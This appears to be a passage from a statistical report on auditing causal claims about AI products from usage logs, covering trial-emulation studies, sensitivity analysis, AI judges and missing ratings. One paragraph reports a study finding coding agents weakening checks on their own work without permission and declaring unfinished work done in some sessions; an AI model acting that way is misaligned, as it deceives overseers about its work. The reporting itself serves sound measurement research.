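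The correlation between the trials' results and the imitations' was 0.82, and 66% of the imitations gave an estimate inside the trial's 95% confidence interval. These figures were 0.93 and 88% for the 16 trials that the team could imitate closely, and 0.53 and 50% for the other 16. This split is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team devised its measure of closeness after the fact. Two of the trials were still running when the team imitated them, and both imitations later agreed with the results. However, one of those trials had such a wide 95% interval (0.59 to 2.79) that almost any estimate would have agreed with it.

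Individual trials show more about what goes wrong. The figures that follow are hazard ratios, where a value below 1 means fewer bad outcomes with the drug being tested.

| Trial | Experiment | Insurance data, unadjusted | Insurance data, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| SAVOR-TIMI (diabetes) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| PLATO (heart disease) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
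| IMPACT (lung disease) | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

In the comparison with the LEADER trial, adjustment removed most of the bias. The trial had used a placebo, which nobody takes in ordinary care, so the team's comparison group was people starting another drug that shouldn't affect the outcome. They did the same for SAVOR-TIMI, but used a much cheaper, older class of drug. The people taking it probably differed in income and education, which insurance records capture poorly, and the trial drug appeared to prevent heart problems when the trial had found no effect. Comparing paying users of a new AI model with free users of an old one would risk the same error.

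The imitation of PLATO started too late, because patients in the trial began treatment in hospital but the insurance data showed only prescriptions filled after they left. It therefore excluded everyone who died in hospital and missed the early days of treatment, when the drug probably did much of its good. A log analysis that includes only accounts active for at least a week after a launch would similarly leave out anyone who quit after a bad first day. The unadjusted figure for PLATO matches the trial exactly, presumably by luck.

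IMPACT required participants to stop their usual treatment when the trial began, which can temporarily make the disease worse. Patients in ordinary care don't do this. An experiment that took away programmers' usual tools before giving them an AI assistant would differ from deployment logs in much the same way.

### Wrong answers or different questions

Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023) argue in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* that mismatches like IMPACT's change the estimand, so an observational study that disagrees with a trial may be correctly answering a slightly different question. They examined 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs, whose results differed by about 1.9 times as much as chance would explain. After they accounted for treatment that began in hospital, treatment that patients had to stop, and drugs that were slow to work, the figure fell to 1.0. This would leave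 little disagreement for hidden confounding to explain.

That is probably too optimistic, because Heyard and colleagues chose those three features by comparing 1,024 statistical models on only 29 pairs. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 106 pairs from 49 studies. The correlation was higher for the closer imitations (0.83) than overall (0.58). But having to stop earlier treatment, which explained more than any other single feature in Heyard and colleagues' analysis, made no difference in the review, and the review's best combination of features explained only about a tenth of the variation. The imitations' estimates were on average neither higher nor lower than the trials', but about four in ten differed from the trial's estimate by 20% or more, so an auditor checking a single claim can't rely on the average.

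The defence doesn't work for the advertising study, because both of its estimates concern the same ad, people, outcome and weeks. The disagreement must therefore come from bias or chance, and with millions of users per experiment, chance can't explain much of it.

### Comparisons involving AI products

No published study appears to have made an equally direct comparison for an AI product, although experiments and log studies of products in real use exist separately. The nearest tests for language models use logs that researchers built themselves, such as Tsiourvas and colleagues' artificial routing log. Jin and Syrgkanis tested six families of estimators on partly simulated data and on stored results from summarising and coding tasks, and no family was best in every test.

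*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks. With coding time held constant, they completed 40.5% more pull requests (proposed changes to code) in the weeks when they used the Copilot assistant most than in weeks when they didn't use it. Comparing engineers with themselves removes lasting differences such as skill, but some weeks may bring work that suits Copilot. The result held up when the study tested other explanations, including a shift towards easier tasks. A field experiment on Copilot also found more pull requests per week, though the researchers called their estimates "not very precise", according to *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026). The two results agree in direction, but the experiment can't show whether 40.5% is right. Their estimands also differ, since the experiment measured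 the effect of being offered Copilot rather than of using it heavily for a week.

Other evidence on coding tools seems to conflict. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites both a 2025 trial by the evaluator METR, in which AI slowed down 16 experienced open-source developers, and company data on 22,000 developers that show individual gains. The developers, tools and outcomes all differ, so we can learn little from this comparison about how well adjustment works.

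Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results, are a similar case. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that users clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one, but it makes no causal claim. Searches that trigger a summary may lead to fewer clicks anyway. However, *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) reports that a two-week field experiment by Agarwal and Sen with 1,000 users found that the summaries substantially reduce clicks.

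*Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* reports that software which highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy helped doctors find more of them in several randomised trials, while several studies of routine practice found no gain. The paper's own study wasn't randomised and did find a gain, whereas some randomised trials in everyday settings did not. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, doctors found growths in 34.5% of patients with the software and 32.9% without it. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, the rates were 38.4% and 37.7%. The setting may therefore matter more than whether a study is randomised, although both trials were too small to rule out a gain of several points.

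A comparison group matters when evaluating AI scribes, which write up doctors' notes from recorded consultations. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which users' time on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit. Non-users' time also fell, from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes, so at most 0.2 of the 0.5 minutes saved seems to be due to the scribe. Even that difference may have another cause, because early adopters tend to differ from other doctors, as *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* points out.

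### How far these results carry over

Like Facebook's ad system, a model router chooses automatically in each case, using predictions of the outcome, and may change while the log is being compiled. But a router's choice can be much easier to reconstruct, because it doesn't depend on rival bids or on whether the user scrolls far enough to see an ad. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) says that technology firms don't routinely log the probability of each choice because calculating it takes a lot of computation when there are many items to choose from. That reason doesn't apply to a router that picks between two or three models.

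When users choose the model themselves, the drug studies look like the better guide, though they overstate how closely adjusted estimates from AI logs would match experiments. Insurance records contain diagnoses and earlier prescriptions, which are among a doctor's main reasons for choosing a drug, and they record fairly reliable outcomes such as hospital stays. Few AI logs record why a user prefers a model, and the outcome is often that user's own opinion of the reply.

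An adjusted estimate is therefore most trustworthy when the log holds everything the router used, both models could have received the same requests, and counting starts when the router chooses. Without those conditions, the advertising results give a more realistic picture of how biased the estimate could be. Gordon and colleagues note that a biased estimate can still lead an advertiser to the right decision, but that is little help to an auditor checking the size of a claimed effect. The gaps these studies measured between adjusted and experimental estimates can help the auditor decide how much hidden bias a finding should withstand.

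## Measuring how much hidden bias a finding could survive

The last of the three audit steps is a sensitivity analysis. The auditor calculates how strong a missing confounder would have to be to overturn the finding, then judges whether a confounder that strong is plausible.

The term "sensitivity analysis" also covers checks on statistical assumptions. Díaz, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science*, separate these checks from checks on causal assumptions, which data can't test. Adding an algorithm to a super learner or tightening the bound on the propensities is a statistical check. Held-out records show which algorithm predicts better, but not whether the people who used the large model were more skilled in some way that nobody recorded. Outcome regression, weighting and TMLE can also agree closely on an effect that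 a hidden confounder produced. A vendor's report can therefore list ten robustness checks, none of which addresses hidden bias.

### Expert users

Suppose that some users are experts at writing prompts and that the log doesn't record who they are. With the same model and the same difficulty of request, experts succeed 25 points more often than other people. If experts send a share p of some group of requests, that group's success rate is 25 × p points higher than if they had sent none. The hidden bias is then a simple product:

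bias = 25 points × (experts' share of the large model's requests − experts' share of the small model's requests)

We compare the shares within each difficulty level and average the differences over the levels. This average difference would have to be 7.5 ÷ 25 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points, to erase the 7.5-point effect. A difference of about 22 points would bring the lower end of the 95% interval, 5.6, to zero. If the 10,000 requests came from only 500 users, the interval would start at about 4.2, and a difference of about 17 points would bring that to zero.

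The formula assumes that expertise helps equally with both models. The log also limits which hidden factors are possible, because no success rate can exceed 100%. The large model succeeded on 95% of its easy requests. If experts do 25 points better than others, they must have sent at least 80% of those requests and, by the same reasoning, at least 60% of the small model's easy requests. For the experts' share of easy requests to differ by 30 points between the models, the shares would have to be something like 95% for the large model and 65% for the small one.

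Whether that much hidden bias is plausible depends on how requests reached the models. If the router used only the prompt and the auditor adjusted for the information it used, that much bias would be surprising. If users picked the model themselves, experts might well have chosen the large one more often.

### Ratios and the E-value

Epidemiologists often do this calculation with ratios. Let a be how many times as common the hidden factor is among the large model's requests as among the small model's, and b how many times as likely it makes success. Both are measured within difficulty levels. The largest ratio of success rates that the factor could produce on its own is

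(a × b) ÷ (a + b − 1)

The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017, is the answer when a and b are equal. Setting both to E and the result to the observed ratio R gives

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

In the router example, R is 77.5 ÷ 70, or 1.107, so E is about 1.45. A factor that was 1.45 times as common among the large model's requests and made success 1.45 times as likely could explain the whole effect. If the factor made success only 1.3 times as likely, it would have to be about 1.7 times as common to explain the effect. The lower end of the ratio's 95% interval is about 1.08, which gives an E-value of 1.37.

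Such numbers can be compared with two medical cases that Díaz and colleagues describe. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and others calculated that a hidden factor could explain the link between smoking and lung cancer only if it raised the probability of smoking ninefold. None of the factors researchers proposed, including genetic and hormonal ones, came close. Observational studies of hormone replacement therapy suggested that it protected women's hearts, until randomised trials found that it raised the risk of cardiovascular disease. A later analysis showed that a hidden factor linked to the treatment by an odds ratio of 1.13 could have explained the apparent benefit, though some controversy about the therapy remains. The router result is much closer to the hormone therapy case than to the smoking case.

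A finding with a narrow confidence interval can still be vulnerable to hidden bias. Díaz and colleagues also cite a study in which adding one steroid to another cut deaths and hospice discharges among patients with septic shock by 3.7 percentage points (95% interval 3.1 to 4.2). A confounder that raised the likelihood of both treatment and outcome by 37% would have been enough to explain away that reduction.

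The E-value depends on whether the outcome is defined as success or failure, which is awkward for auditors because a vendor can report whichever value is larger. In the same router data, the failure rate was 30% with the small model and 22.5% with the large one. That ratio is 1.33, which gives an E-value of 2.0, larger than the E-value for success. Both values are correct, but they differ because a factor's effect on failure is not the same quantity as its effect on success.

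### How much a hidden factor could explain

Another family of methods measures a hidden factor by how much variation it would explain. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, developed the approach for linear regression. It doesn't require assumptions about how the hidden factors are distributed, and it allows for several of them acting together. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extended it to estimates that use machine learning. For an average effect, the bias can be no larger than

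√( R²<sub>Y</sub> × R²<sub>A</sub> ÷ (1 − R²<sub>A</sub>) ) × S

R²<sub>Y</sub> is how much of the variation in success the hidden factor would explain, as a share of what the model and the measured variables leave unexplained. R²<sub>A</sub> is the corresponding measure for the choice of model. It equals 1 minus the ratio of two averages of 1 ÷ [g(1 − g)], where g is the propensity score. The numerator uses g without the hidden factor, and the denominator uses g with it. The last term, S, is computed from the log. S² is the average squared prediction error times the average squared propensity weight. In the router example, S² is 0.162 × 6.25, so S is about 1.01.

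Setting the two shares equal gives a single number, the robustness value, which is 7.2% in the router example. Hidden factors can't reduce the estimate to zero if both shares are below 7.2%, even if they bias it as much as their strength allows. The robustness value for the lower end of the interval is about 5.4%.

Chernozhukov and colleagues show how to judge a robustness value in a study of 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that some American employers offer. People eligible for a plan had $19,559 more in net financial assets than others, and about $8,000 to $9,000 more after adjustment for characteristics such as income and age. The robustness value was 4.5% in one model and 5.4% in the other. Their argument for what hidden bias is plausible is persuasive because it starts from a real mechanism with a known maximum. Firms that offer plans often match employees' contributions, up to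 5% of salary. From that limit, applied over three years, they estimated that unrecorded features of firms could explain about 4% of the remaining variation in assets and, more roughly, 3% of that in eligibility. In the simpler model, confounding of this size could bias the estimate by $4,196, and the lower confidence limit for the effect would still be positive, at $2,497.

When no such mechanism is available, analysts often use a measured variable as a benchmark. *Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias* (2023) describes this as working out which strengths of hidden confounding would be a problem, then trying to rule them out by comparison with variables in the data. In the router example, difficulty is the only available benchmark. An analysis that left it out would be missing a factor with an R²<sub>Y</sub> of 12% and an R²<sub>A</sub> of 36%. With S recalculated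 for that analysis, the largest bias the formula allows is about 22.5 points, which matches the actual bias in the raw comparison. A second, unmeasured factor as strong as difficulty would easily overturn the result.

### Capping the odds

A third way to describe a hidden factor is by how far it shifts the odds of treatment. The marginal sensitivity model puts a cap, Λ, on that shift:

1 ÷ Λ ≤ (odds of the large model, given measured and hidden factors) ÷ (odds given measured factors alone) ≤ Λ

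An older model by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum instead caps the ratio of the odds of treatment between two cases that look the same in the data. A cap of 1 means there is no hidden confounding, and the auditor raises the cap until the conclusion fails.

The small model succeeded on 50% of the hard requests it received, but it might have done better or worse on those that went to the large model. With Λ at 1.2, its success rate on them could have been anywhere from 41.7% to 58.3%. Calculating such ranges for both models and both levels of difficulty gives an average effect between 2.8 and 12.0 points. The lower limit reaches zero when Λ is about 1.35, or about 1.25 once the auditor allows for sampling error. At 1.35, a hard request that seemed to have an 80% chance of going to the large model had a true chance between 75% and 84%. Users' tastes could easily produce a shift that small.

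The finding in *Freshwater fisheries conservation can increase biodiversity* is less sensitive to hidden bias by this measure. Raising Rosenbaum's cap from 1 to 2 lowered the estimate from 29 to 19 in the worst case, and the result remained statistically significant.

Chernozhukov and colleagues object that these caps are stricter than necessary, because they must hold for every case, while the bias depends on averages. Suppose that in a deployment log one user in 500 picks the large model 98% of the time and everybody else splits evenly. Λ then has to be about 49, although so few users can hardly change the average. In the omitted-variable formula, average precision, the 1 ÷ [g(1 − g)] term above, rises by only 2%. The omitted-variable formula therefore seems the better measure for logs in which users choose the model.

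### Shifting the whole interval

Targeted learning has its own method, from Díaz and van der Laan (2013), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference under Unmeasured Confounding and Measurement Error Problems*. It skips the hidden factor and varies the causal gap directly. If δ is the statistical estimand minus the causal one, then

corrected estimate = estimate − δ

corrected 95% interval = estimate − δ ± 1.96 × standard error

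| Causal gap δ, in points | Difference in expert share that would cause it | Corrected effect | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | −10 points | 10.0 | 8.1 to 11.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 5.6 to 9.4 |
| 2.5 | 10 points | 5.0 | 3.1 to 6.9 |
| 5.6 | 22 points | 1.9 | 0.0 to 3.8 |
| 7.5 | 30 points | 0.0 | −1.9 to 1.9 |

The top row is a reminder that hidden bias can also conceal part of an effect, for example if experts prefer the small model.

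Díaz and van der Laan point out that the analyst computes the estimate only once, and that for each value of δ the result keeps the properties of the original estimator, such as double robustness. δ can also represent confounding, measurement error and dropout together, because the cause of the gap doesn't matter, but this makes it harder to judge than a named factor. *Sensitivity analysis for causal effects with generalized linear models* describes this trade-off for the broader class of methods that measure the departure from exchangeability. The analyst doesn't have to think of particular confounders, but the numbers may be more abstract.

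Williamson and colleagues compare the hidden gap with the adjustment for measured confounders, which makes its size easier to judge. Their study of painkillers and kidney injury found no clear effect after adjustment. It would have taken a hidden gap of 2.7 points, about 1.4 times as large as the adjustment, to produce a clear finding of harm. In the router example, adjusting for difficulty moved the estimate by 22.5 points, and a hidden gap only a third as large would erase the effect.

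### A drug for Chagas disease

The best range for δ comes from evidence independent of the estimate. Díaz and colleagues illustrate this with nifurtimox, a drug for Chagas disease, which is a parasitic infection that can damage the heart decades later. They asked whether the drug clears signs of the parasite from patients' blood over 30 years. A randomised trial of that length would be too expensive, and the observational study they used at first seems unable to answer the question.

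| | Nifurtimox | No treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Blood tests became negative | 16 | 1 |
| Blood tests stayed positive | 3 | 27 |
| Lost to follow-up | 36 | 321 |
| Total | 55 | 349 |

Doctors hadn't assigned the drug at random, and over 90% of the untreated patients were lost to follow-up. Díaz and colleagues counted all 36 missing treated patients as failures, which leaves a success rate of 16 in 55, or 29%. To estimate the effect on the treated patients, they then subtracted the predicted share who would have recovered without the drug. That prediction could be badly wrong, but it can't be below zero. So the analysis can exaggerate the benefit by no more than the true rate at which such patients recover untreated. That rate is the upper limit on the causal gap, and doctors know something about it.

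The result ruled out a null effect as long as that rate was below 19%. Two studies of children had put the rate at about 5%, and a meta-analysis of adults had put it at 2%. Díaz and colleagues suggest that a plan could have set the maximum at 10%, twice the higher figure, before anyone saw the result. The plan is hypothetical, since they present the case as an illustration, but it shows that an auditor should find the outside evidence, add a margin, and write the limit down before computing the estimate.

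Outside evidence can also be wrong. Díaz and colleagues write that all the epidemiological studies suggest a rate of recovery without treatment below 5%. But Vizcaya, Grossmann and colleagues (2021) had followed 1,497 adults in Argentina and reported an "uncommonly high rate" of such recovery in *Serological response to nifurtimox in adult patients with chronic Chagas disease*. Treated patients' tests still turned negative at about 2.2 times the rate of untreated patients', so the drug may well work. But a ceiling of 5% would have been overconfident, which is a good argument for the margin.

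The method works because recovery without treatment is rare. It would suit a claim that an AI system solves a kind of problem people rarely solved before. It is useless for the router because the small model already succeeds on 70% of requests, so the method only caps the gap at 70 points, which is too high to rule anything out.

### Outcomes the model can't have affected

Auditors can sometimes detect hidden bias with a negative control, an outcome that the treatment can't have influenced. If an analysis finds an effect on that outcome, the analysis must be biased. Díaz and colleagues cite a comparison of COVID-19 vaccines among US veterans. Researchers think a vaccine can't affect infections in the first ten days after vaccination, so a difference between the groups in those days would mean that they weren't comparable.

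For an AI log, a natural choice is an outcome recorded before anyone used the new model. Suppose users could switch to a new model on launch day. The auditor takes each user's success rate from the week before, when everyone had the old model, and runs the planned analysis on it with the same adjustments. The estimated effect should be zero. If users who later switched already had a success rate 3 points higher after those adjustments, the new model can't have caused the difference.

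The auditor could use those 3 points as an estimate of δ, which would reduce an estimated effect of 7.5 points to 4.5. The control also has sampling error, so if its standard error is also about 1 point and the two errors are independent, the interval runs from about 1.8 to 7.2. The subtraction is right only if the hidden factor matters equally in both weeks. Expertise might matter equally, but a difficult project that began on launch day wouldn't show up in the earlier week. For the same reason, a control result of zero doesn't prove that the main estimate is unbiased.

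Earlier success is one of the best variables to adjust for, but an auditor can't use the same data both to adjust and to test for hidden bias. If the log covers two earlier weeks, the auditor can adjust for success in one and run the test on the other. Some users may also switch because the old model failed them in an earlier week. Those failures are then a confounder that the log records, and the auditor should adjust for them before looking for a hidden one.

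### Arguments against these methods

The choice of range can be arbitrary. Someone who wants the router effect to survive can declare that δ is at most 5 points, and an opponent can say 10. But an analyst who reports no range is assuming that δ is zero, which is rarely the most plausible value. With no assumptions about the unseen outcomes, the router effect could be anywhere between −57.5 and +42.5 points, so even its sign is unknown. Reporting the threshold at which the conclusion fails lets readers apply their own range, and fixing the range beforehand stops the vendor from choosing one to fit the result.

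The rest of the complaint is serious for AI, where there is little evidence for setting a range. Dang and colleagues advise that if the expected effect is small and the plausible gap is wide, the study may not produce a result that people can act on. Given the gaps that researchers have measured between logs and experiments elsewhere, this will often be the case for a claimed improvement of two or three points.

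E-values can also become a ritual, printed at the end of a paper without any discussion of what the hidden factor might be. This is easy to do because the formula needs only the published ratio. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* stresses that an E-value does not correct for confounding and only shows how much of it would matter. Díaz and colleagues want the confounder specified in real-world terms, since experts can't say how strong an unnamed factor might be. They also criticise the assumptions behind some E-value analyses, such as that the confounder is linked equally strongly to treatment and outcome. An auditor can address most of these criticisms by translating the E-value into concrete terms, as with the 30-point difference in expert users, which a product team could debate. The robustness value can be misused in the same way, since Cinelli and Hazlett designed their measures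 for routine reporting.

Benchmarks can understate or overstate the possible hidden bias. In the Facebook study of shared links, adjusting for age and gender removed 28% of the bias. Analysts with only those two variables might have assumed that no hidden factor was much stronger, and they would have missed the sharing history that accounted for most of the bias. In the router example, the benchmark probably overstates the hidden bias, because the designers built the router to sort requests by difficulty and an accidental confounder is unlikely to be as strong. Chernozhukov and colleagues allow the comparison when the analyst has reasons to think the hidden factor is weaker than the measured one. Those reasons have to come from knowing how people or routers choose models.

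Frauen and colleagues write that how to adapt sensitivity analysis to the evaluation of language models is still largely an open question. Kireyev's study of refusals shows that the formulas carry over, but nobody has published a defensible range for how much bias hidden factors such as prompting skill or taste in prose could cause. Companies that run A/B tests could start to supply one by analysing ordinary logs from the same products and periods, and publishing how far the results differ from those of the tests.

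## Outcomes scored by AI and records that are missing

In the router example, the log shows whether each request succeeded. Real logs mostly hold text, and someone has to read it to decide whether a reply was correct, rude or dangerous. When there are millions of chats, another AI model, called a judge or a classifier, usually does this. The audit then uses that model's labels as its outcomes, and those labels can be wrong.

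Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, had an AI judge read about 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. In the public SWE-chat collection, the judge found severe "monitor evasion", where an agent weakens the checks on its work without permission, in 1.9% of sessions. It found severe overselling, such as declaring unfinished work done, in 1.8%. Zhang warns against using the data to compare models, because each model ran on a different, non-random subset of the sessions. Even with random assignment, the judge's errors could make two equally good models look different.

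### False alarms that differ between models

Suppose two models each show a harmful behaviour in 0.1% of chats. A classifier catches 90% of the real cases from either model. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the first model's chats without the behaviour and 0.2% of the second's, perhaps because the second model quotes harmful requests when it refuses them.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
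| Chats | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chats with the behaviour | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real cases flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Innocent chats flagged | 999 | 1,998 |
| All flags | 1,899 | 2,898 |

The second model appears 53% worse, though the two behave identically and the classifier is right about 99.8% of the second model's chats. In general,

flagged rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

where p is the true rate of the behaviour, s is the detection rate (the share of real cases that the classifier catches) and f is the false-alarm rate. When p is tiny, f can contribute more to the total than the behaviour does.

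Differences in s matter too. If the second model's harmful replies were subtler and the classifier caught only 60% of them, with false alarms at 0.1% for both models, the second would look 16% better. When s and f are the same for both models, the classifier can't create an effect where there is none, but it usually shrinks a real one. With s at 90% and f at 0.1%, a true fall from 0.2% to 0.1% appears as a 32% fall instead of a 50% one.

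These errors can easily account for the improvement a vendor claims. If the flagged rate drops from 1% to 0.6% after a launch, a drop of 0.4 percentage points in the false-alarm rate would explain all of it. The false-alarm rate may have fallen because the vendor upgraded the classifier at the same time. Rescoring both months with one version of the classifier rules out that explanation, but that version may still have different error rates on the two models' outputs. Frauen and colleagues list known biases of AI judges, including a preference for their own output, which is a particular problem when a vendor uses its new model as the judge.

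### Correcting the judge with human labels

People can't read a million chats, but they can read a few hundred. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine a small set of trusted labels with a large set of machine predictions and still get valid confidence intervals, whatever algorithm made the predictions. For an average, the formula, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives it, amounts to

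estimate = λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled chats) + average over the labelled chats of (human label − λ × judge's label)

The first part uses the judge's scores for the whole log, and the second corrects for the judge's average error. The number λ sets how much weight the judge's scores get. When λ is 0, the formula reduces to the average of the human labels.

Suppose people label 500 chats chosen at random, and the AI judge scores those and 10,000 others. The judge approves 80% of the 10,000. Among the 500, it approves 81% and people approve 72%, so its approval rate is 9 points too high. With λ at 1, the estimated share of chats that people would approve is 80 − 9 = 71%.

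The gain in precision depends on how often the judge and the people agree. If the judge approved but the people rejected 11% of the labelled chats, and the reverse happened in 2%, the margin of error falls from 3.9 points with human labels alone to 3.2. The best value of λ, about 0.72, lowers it to 3.0, the same as about 860 human labels alone would give. For any λ fixed in advance, a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Frauen and colleagues say it is still an open question how large such gains are in practice.

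This is the one-step estimator in another setting. The AI judge's score replaces the outcome regression's prediction, and the probability that a person labels a chat replaces the propensity score. That probability is known because the auditor chose the chats to label at random.

In a comparison, each model needs its own correction. If the AI judge scores the new model 9 points too high and the old one 3 points too high, an auditor who pools equal numbers of human labels from the two models will subtract 6 points from both, leaving a false effect of 6 points. The human labellers shouldn't know which model wrote each reply. If they, like the judge, favour long replies, the corrected scores will still favour them, because the formula corrects the judge's scores towards the human labels and not towards the truth.

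Random sampling is inefficient for rare behaviours. In the first example, about one in 1,000 random chats would contain the behaviour. The auditor can instead sample separately from the flagged and unflagged chats and weight the results by the known sampling rates. After reading 500 flagged chats from each model, the auditor would find that about 47% of the first model's flags are real and 31% of the second's. The estimate for each model is then about 900 real cases, plus or minus about 100, so the false effect disappears.

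Missed cases are much harder to find. Each model has about 100 among roughly 998,000 unflagged chats, so reading 3,000 of those chats would probably turn up none. An auditor can therefore correct for false alarms with fairly little effort but may be unable to show that the detection rate is the same for both models.

### When raters skip the hard ones

The correction fails if the labelled chats aren't a random sample. Suppose the judge scores short replies 3 points too high and long ones 15 points too high, and half of all replies are long. Its average error is 9 points, as before. But raters finish 90% of the short replies and only 30% of the long ones, so three-quarters of the labels come from short replies. The measured error is 6 points, and the estimate is 74% instead of 71%.

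Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, correct for this and for a second problem, that the people and chats in a rating study may differ from those in deployment. They also ask the AI judge to rate each reply as a person with a given age, education and so on would. In words, their estimator is

estimate = average over deployment chats of μ + average over rating-study records of α × (human rating − μ)

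Here μ is a model's prediction of the human rating, based on the rater, the chat and the AI judge's score. The weight α is zero if the rater didn't finish. Otherwise it is

α = (how common this kind of case is in deployment, relative to the study) ÷ (chance that the rater finishes it)

In the example, the study and the deployment have the same mix of chats, so a finished rating of a short reply gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11 and one of a long reply gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.3 = 3.33. With these weights, the measured error returns to 9 points. The estimator is doubly robust, so it needs a good enough model of either the ratings or the weights, not both.

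Guerdan and colleagues tested it on one invented dataset and two built from real conversations, PRISM and DICES. They varied how far the study differed from deployment, how many ratings were missing and how good the judge was, with 40 trials per setting. The table shows how often each method's 95% interval contained the true average rating, as an average over the settings.

| Method | Invented data | PRISM | DICES |
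|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the human ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| AI judge alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prediction-powered inference, with tuned λ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Prediction-powered inference, recalibrated | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weight built from two separate models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weight learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

Learning the weight directly helps because dividing one model's prediction by another's gives erratic weights when the data are text.

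Coverage near zero makes the errors look larger than they were. On PRISM's scale of 1 to 100, prediction-powered inference with a tuned λ was off by about 1 point on average, while the best method was off by about half a point. The intervals from prediction-powered inference were only about 1 point wide, so they almost never contained the true value. An error of that size would be tolerable in an audit of a 10-point improvement, but not in an audit of a 1-point improvement.

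The tests were also easier than a deployment log would be. The "human" ratings in the PRISM test came from GPT-5, and most of the judges were simulated by adding errors to human ratings. Real judges agreed with people less well on DICES, where the correlation with human ratings was 0.43 for GPT-5's scores and 0.23 for those of an older, smaller model. The method also assumes that the same kind of person reading the same kind of chat would give the same rating in the study as in deployment. It can correct only for reasons for skipping a chat that are captured in the data, which in these tests consisted of the raters' characteristics and 15 numbers summarizing each text.

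### Ratings, deletions and people who quit

The original rating studies lost a fairly small share of their participants. Guerdan and colleagues report that 15.4% of raters in DICES failed attention checks and 6.9% of the people who joined PRISM never rated anything. In ordinary use, most people never press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, so an analysis of rated chats leaves out nearly all chats.

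Selection bias arises when the records available for analysis differ systematically from the ones the question is about. It can make one model appear better than another even if the company assigned the models at random. Suppose each model handles 10,000 chats and succeeds in 80% of them, but only the new model ends its successful chats with a friendly request for feedback.

| | Old model | New model |
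|---|---|---|
| Successful chats | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Successful chats with a rating | 160 (2%) | 480 (6%) |
| Failed chats | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Failed chats with a rating | 200 (10%) | 200 (10%) |
| Success rate among rated chats | 44% | 71% |

The new model appears 26 points better than the old one, although it is no better. Even when users' rating habits stay the same, the estimated size of an effect can be wrong. If users kept the rating habits they had with the old model, a real improvement from 80% to 84% would appear as one from 44% to 51%.

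Reweighting doesn't correct the table, because the chance of a rating depends on success, and the log doesn't show success for the unrated chats. An AI judge could score those chats, but it would see only the text, which may not reveal whether the advice worked when the user tried it. It would be better to ask the users in a random 1% of chats whether the problem is solved, with the same wording for both models, and to record who was asked. Some people will ignore the question, but the auditor will know how many, and can work out how much their outcomes would have to differ from those of the people who answered to change the conclusion.

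Some chats leave no text behind, because the user deleted them or the company promised not to keep them. Even a small loss can distort the estimated rate of a rare behaviour, since people may delete the chats that went badly. For example, if 2% of chats are missing and the behaviour occurred in 5% of those and 0.1% of the rest, the true rate is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5%, or about 0.2%, twice the rate in the remaining chats. A company can respect a deletion and still keep a daily count of deleted chats for each model version. The auditor can then do this calculation and check whether deletions rose after a launch.

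When people quit, their records stop. Suppose 1,000 people get a new version, and 600 have a good first week and 400 have a bad one. After a good week, 90% are still there in week four, and 80% of those solve their problem that week. After a bad week, 50% are still there in week four, and 50% of those solve their problem. The success rate among everyone who stayed is 72%. To account for the people who left, we can weight each person who stayed by the inverse of their group's chance of staying. Each person then counts 1.11 times after a good week and twice after a bad one, and the success rate is 68%.

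The first week comes after the launch, so comparing only users who had a bad first week would repeat the mistake of adjusting for follow-up messages. The weights avoid this because they only make up for the users who left, and the average still covers all 1,000. The weighted estimate is right if users who left after a bad week would have done as well as those who stayed after one. But those who left probably had worse weeks, so 68% may still be too high.

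### When a search finds nothing

Many safety claims say that a company looked for a behaviour and didn't find it. How much that is worth depends on the number of records and on the detection rate. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of chats and the search catches a share s of cases, each chat produces a detection with probability p × s. The chance of no detections in n independent chats is

(1 − p × s)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n × p × s)

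Suppose cases occur at rate p and a search of n chats detects each one with probability s. The chance of finding none falls to 5% when n × p × s is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on p is about 3 ÷ (n × s). If a search of a million chats with 50% detection finds nothing, the rate could still be as high as 6 cases per million, which is 6,000 cases a month for a service with a billion monthly chats. With 5% detection, the limit is 60 per million. By the same formula, finding no missed cases in 3,000 unflagged chats is weak evidence that few were missed, because the rate could still be 0.1%, or about 1,000 cases per million chats.

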